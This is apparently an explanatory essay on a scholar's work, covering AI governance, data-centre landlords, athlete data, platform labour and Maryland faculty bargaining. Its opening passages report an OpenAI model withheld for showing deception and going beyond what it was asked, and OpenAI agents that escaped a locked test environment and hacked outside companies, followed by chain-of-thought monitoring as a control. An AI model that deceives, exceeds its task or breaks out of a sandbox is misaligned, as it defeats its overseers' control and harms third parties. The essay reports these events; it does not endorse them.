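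The ban still leaves room for better building, because a company with a general image generator can comply by adding safeguards. The agreement behind the ban prohibits marketing systems that are made for nudification or that lack reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The ban was also part of a package that the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents as helping European competitiveness. The same law gave industry up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* explains.

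OpenAI is a more direct comparison because it was in the original sample. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The Associated Press headline *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) calls this a delay, and OpenAI did release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which Zvi Mowshowitz covered in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI did what the Toronto drafters had asked companies to consider when it withheld a model it had already built, but it then built another.

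OpenAI's earlier decision to pause training came closer to not building. In July, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, the company set out its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The main measures are secure research environments, more alignment research and wider monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The monitoring is close to what Greene, Hoffmann and Stark called machine translation, and all three measures are forms of better building.

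"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, treats the speed of AI development as something people can choose, which makes it less deterministic than the older statements. Its signatories did not ask for a slowdown now, but asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's message of support, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need "at some point in the future". The call for cooperation between companies, and eventually governments, also brings business back into the discussion, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. But it does not address who owns the companies or who profits from them.

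Expert control has survived best. All 1,134 of the letter's first-day signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked at companies building frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A letter signed by executives and staff together is hardly workplace democracy in the chapter's sense. The European ban is different, since elected politicians voted for it. OpenAI's rules for withholding a model are much stricter than anything in the 2015 statement, but insiders still apply them. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for each model, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice, much as Axon's could ignore its ethics board.

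## Internet property, platform work and faculty unions, 2022 to 2026

Greene's "Landlords of the Internet", published in *Social Studies of Science* in October 2022, is about who owns the buildings that house the internet. In the abstract, Greene argues that the warehouses that store the cloud's data and connect the world's networks belong to "commercial real estate barons" rather than to technology firms like Google and Facebook. A University of Maryland summary gives Equinix and Digital Realty as examples of these landlords, and the technology firms as their tenants.

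### From exchange point to real estate

The internet consists of separate networks, so a message from one company's customer to another's has to pass between networks somewhere. TeleGeography's *What Are Data Centers?* retells an industry legend about how private companies came to run the places where this happens. In this story, people from a few network companies in northern Virginia decided over beers in 1992 to connect their systems, as the federal government had already done. Other operators copied their exchange, MAE-East, and companies, Equinix among the first, began to open colocation centres, buildings where many carriers install equipment and pass traffic to one another.

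These buildings became far more important in 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired the publicly funded backbone that had carried much of the country's internet traffic. Commercial carriers took over, and the foundation had chosen a few privately run exchanges, including MAE-East, where they could connect their networks. Greene writes that the United States granted the internet's landlords "an empire" at the moment of commercialisation. That account is slightly too simple for Virginia, where engineers had set up their exchange before it had any official role. But private exchanges became much more valuable once carriers had no public backbone to use.

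One Wilshire, an office building in downtown Los Angeles, illustrates what the landlords are selling. Cables enter under the street, pass through closets in the parking garage and climb to a fourth-floor "Meet Me Room", where carriers split and share their main fibre-optic lines. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *One Wilshire, California* attributes the high value of rack space there to the number of major cables that reach the room.

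Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that bets against companies it criticises, says Equinix makes money mainly by leasing rack space and charging for interconnection, a fast direct link between two customers. Each service makes the other more valuable. If fifty networks already have equipment in a building, a newcomer can reach all of them with short cables, and its arrival gives the next company another reason to come. A tenant that leaves has to rebuild those links elsewhere. The landlord can therefore charge more than the owner of an equally cool and well-powered room on the edge of town. Economists call this extra income rent, because it comes from controlling a scarce location.

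Equinix and Digital Realty acquired many of their best locations by buying other companies. Equinix bought Switch and Data, an American exchange and colocation business, in 2010, and nearly tripled its portfolio of data centres over the next seven years. Digital Realty grew out of a private equity fund's data-centre holdings. It mainly leased large blocks of space to banks and technology companies until it bought Telx, which specialised in interconnection.

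In 2017 Equinix bought 29 data centres from the telephone company Verizon. One was the NAP of the Americas in Miami, then the fourth-largest internet exchange point in the United States, where 15 undersea cable systems came ashore and more than 120 networks connected. Equinix expected Verizon to become a "substantially larger customer" after the sale. Verizon had sold its buildings and stayed on as a tenant, an arrangement very close to the one Greene describes.

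By then Equinix had also become a real estate investment trust, a company that owns property and pays little or no corporate tax on the income it distributes to shareholders. This helps explain what Greene means by the "double life" of data centres as financial assets. Although the building in Miami can't move, investors anywhere can buy and sell a share of its rent. Greene and Joseph made a similar point about data networks in their 2015 article on the spatial fix.

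### What the landlords control

Greene claims that the landlords have governed the internet as well as profited from it, by shaping how networks physically connect and how companies store and transmit data. Some of their customers evidently felt this power. The Benton Institute's *Equinix, the Internet's Biggest Landlord* describes a dispute between people who saw the internet largely as a utility and companies like Equinix, whose business was built on its connections. Engineers from firms including Netflix and Comcast started a nonprofit association to encourage cheaper alternatives. Their effort suggests a limit to the landlords' power, since the largest tenants can organise against them. Greene calls the internet "a haphazard assembly of different economic and social interests", which is hard to reconcile with a few landlords being fully in charge.

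Other scholars had already compared technology companies to landlords. Sadowski (2019), in *The Internet of Landlords*, treats digital platforms as rentiers, owners who make money by controlling access to something others need. On that view Facebook is a landlord, but in Greene's account it can also be the tenant of a little-known property company. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can pay rent on its servers while collecting rent from the businesses that depend on its platform.

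The article soon entered a debate about "technofeudalism", the idea that a few technology magnates now hold power like that of feudal lords. Malcolm Harris cited it in a New York Magazine article summarised by the University of Maryland College of Information (*New York Magazine*, 2022). But Greene gives little support to the idea that the internet has brought a new economic system. He concludes in the article's abstract that the internet was never an outside shock to capitalism and is a leading example of an economy "increasingly ruled by asset owners like landlords". The growth of Equinix fits this conclusion well, since its managers used mergers, leases and a tax status that owners of shopping malls also use.

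The broadest claim about who owns data centres is harder to defend. According to the college's summary of Harris's article, property trusts own "the vast majority of data centers and the links between them". But Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have built many large data centres of their own, and Google and Meta have invested heavily in undersea cables. AI weakens the landlords' position further in one respect. A company training a large model needs enormous amounts of electricity and many chips in one place, but has much less need to be in the same building as many other networks. It may still lease the site, and whoever owns the land and the power connection can charge for them. Greene's account is most convincing for the crowded exchange buildings where networks meet, and he begins the abstract by conceding that the answer to who owns the internet "depends where you look".

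### Athletes and the quantified organisation

For *The visible body and the invisible organization* (2023), Greene, Nathan Beard, Tamara Clegg and Erianne Weight interviewed 23 elite American college athletes and 26 staff members about the data that athletic departments collect. Departments constantly track, measure and score athletes to improve their performance, but the athletes frequently do not know why staff want a particular piece of data or what will happen to it. Greene had previously studied job applicants in a similar position, who could not see how an employer's software ranked them.

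The gap in knowledge varied with how much money a sport received, the race and gender of its players, and how staff measured performance. Athletes in high-status sports, who were more likely to be Black men, had relatively less freedom to see or dispute their data. But interviews with only 23 athletes can't separate the effect of race from the effects of money and closer supervision, which tend to occur in the same sports.

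Athletes were also generally more comfortable sharing personal data with people further away from them. Privacy worries usually run almost the other way, with people trusting those they know and fearing distant companies. The athletes' preference is probably because people nearby have more power over their daily lives. A coach, unlike a software vendor in another state, can leave a player out of a game after seeing that she slept badly.

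Greene and his co-authors use these findings to develop a theory of the "quantified organization". They argue that such an organisation focuses less on watching individuals than on building "data collectives", groups that managers create by sorting people into categories. Suppose a department pools its players' readings and uses them to decide what counts as poor recovery. If a player refuses to wear a sensor, staff may still judge her against the category her teammates' data helped to make. The harm falls on the group, and no single player can prevent it by withholding consent.

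This is a problem for privacy laws that give rights to individuals. *Athlete data sovereignty*, an article from December 2025, lists the rights in the European Union's data protection law, including the rights to see, correct and erase one's personal data. Athletes find these rights hard to use once their records have spread across several analytical systems, and their consent is often a formality because the organisation has far more bargaining power. Even an athlete who obtained her whole file might not learn how staff drew the categories. If Greene and his co-authors are right about collective harm, athletes would do better to negotiate over the system together.

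They offer the theory for workplaces and schools generally because athletic departments are large organisations that use a lot of data and contain very different groups. A warehouse that times its packers looks like a good match. The comparison is weaker for an office, where employees have less reason to accept measurement of their bodies as part of improving at the job. Interviews with 49 people in college sport can suggest how the categories work, but other researchers would have to look for them elsewhere.

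### Gig work in India and the United States

*Gigs North and South* (Greene and Mawii, 2025) is a short commentary on "platformization", the spread of apps that assign and manage paid work, in India and the United States. It reports no new survey or fieldwork. Greene and Zothan Mawii begin with the long history of formal and informal labour in each country. Formal workers have contracts and legal protections, which informal workers, such as street vendors or domestic workers paid in cash, mostly lack. Greene and Mawii think these older patterns made it easier for gig platforms to take hold in both countries.

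They connect the two countries through uneven and combined development, a Marxist idea associated with Leon Trotsky. He argued that poorer countries combine the newest techniques with surviving older ways of working, rather than simply repeating the stages that richer countries went through. A plausible modern case is an Indian driver who gets his jobs from an app but has no more security than a day labourer.

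Greene and Mawii draw on contemporary Indian Marxists to explain why platforms spread after the 2008 financial crisis. They start from premature deindustrialisation, in which manufacturing jobs stop growing or decline before a country becomes rich. Factories then can't absorb the people who leave farming, and governments face the political problem of what to do with workers the economy doesn't need. Greene and Mawii describe the global spread of gig platforms as a financial response to this problem.

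The first half of this explanation has some independent support. *The Unbearable Lightness of Being a Gig Worker*, a study of 19 women and men in India's gig economy, also finds that platforms build on existing informal labour. It adds that platforms profit from the "reproductive realm", which an account centred on finance could easily miss. This is the household work, much of it unpaid, that keeps a worker fed, rested and able to work the next day.

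The claim about finance is harder to establish. Investors may have funded gig platforms because they hoped for large profits, without considering surplus workers. The platforms could still have eased the political problem, but that would not explain the investment. Cheap smartphones and mobile data also spread after 2008, so the timing fits a technological explanation about as well. The argument would be stronger with evidence that governments or lenders saw gig work as a way to manage unemployment, or that platforms grew fastest where factory jobs had failed to appear.

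### Bargaining rights at Maryland

Greene has also taken part in labour politics at his own workplace. He is vice president of the College Park chapter of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which is both a professional association and a union. Maryland faculty campaign for bargaining rights through United Academics of Maryland, which belongs to the AAUP and the American Federation of Teachers. On 5 February 2026, United Academics submitted Greene's testimony to the state Senate's Finance Committee in favour of a bill for faculty outside the tenure track. These faculty, who include lecturers and adjuncts, have no prospect of a permanent post and often work on successive short contracts.

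Greene told the senators that, as a tenured professor, he had "no higher political priority" than a union for these colleagues. He said they teach five times as much as he does for half the pay, often without an office to see students in. If they teach about climate change or racism, he said, one bad student evaluation or secretly filmed video could get them fired. He added that tenured staff have to take on these colleagues' share of university committee work, and feel their insecurity "as a sort of phantom limb".

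The figures on pay are at least plausible. The MSU Spokesman's *Non-tenured Morgan faculty see ray of hope in new statute* cites a 2024 AAUP report that puts typical adjunct pay at public four-year institutions at about $3,500 to $5,500 a course. At that rate, an adjunct who taught five courses a semester would earn $35,000 to $55,000 over two semesters. Greene overstated his case when he said that Maryland already gave bargaining rights to "every other state employee", because state law also excluded student employees, senior administrators and supervisors, among others.

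Greene said his undergraduate classes rarely had fewer than 75 students because the provost had frozen the college's revenue from undergraduate teaching. He said he couldn't train the future workforce if he couldn't learn their names. He also argued that departments control their spending but not their main sources of income, and that staff who report harassment have to rely on a human resources system that protects the university. An ombudsperson could talk to both sides but could not impose a decision.

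The University System of Maryland objected to the bill in writing. The Maryland General Assembly's *State Personnel* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 32 to 12 on 19 March and the House 96 to 34 on 6 April. Governor Wes Moore approved it on 26 May, and it took effect on 1 July. The Maryland Governor's Office's *Governor Moore Signs Legislation to Expand Housing Access and Strengthen Education* (2026) states that the law extends bargaining rights to thousands of faculty, and that adjuncts and lecturers teach most of the classes at the state's public universities. Previously, according to the Baltimore Banner, only community college faculty could unionise.

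The law is narrower than what Greene wanted. He had said the state left behind 27,000 members of the academic workforce. The law covers faculty whose main work is academic instruction, but excludes those at fully online institutions and those funded entirely by grants, contracts or clinical income. Tenured and tenure-track professors, including Greene, still have no right to bargain. Covered faculty can negotiate over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, which should help with short contracts and low pay. It is less clear whether they could change how the provost divides tuition revenue, and so reduce the size of Greene's classes.

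The Diamondback, the student newspaper, reported in November 2025 that United Academics had spent months campaigning for researchers on grants. According to the AAUP's *Collective Bargaining Win in Maryland Makes History* (2026), two Maryland universities then committed $8.75 million to support researchers threatened by federal cuts. The union won this money without bargaining rights, so it evidently had other sources of influence, but a one-off fund gives researchers less security than a contract. United Academics must still be recognized as the representative of the newly covered faculty before it can negotiate for them, and it plans to seek another law for those left out.

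Greene had also told the senators that he was losing the best graduate students to Michigan and Berkeley, where they would have union contracts. A separate bill gives bargaining rights to graduate assistants at College Park and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, from July 2028, according to HR Law Watch's *Maryland Graduate Assistant Unionization Bill Passes* (2026). The Maryland General Assembly has since published the bill as Chapter 774 of the state's laws.

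Greene did not mention AI in his testimony, although he told the committee that he trains future data scientists and software developers. His critiques of ethical AI and the abstracts of his later papers contain no developed position on catastrophic risk or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
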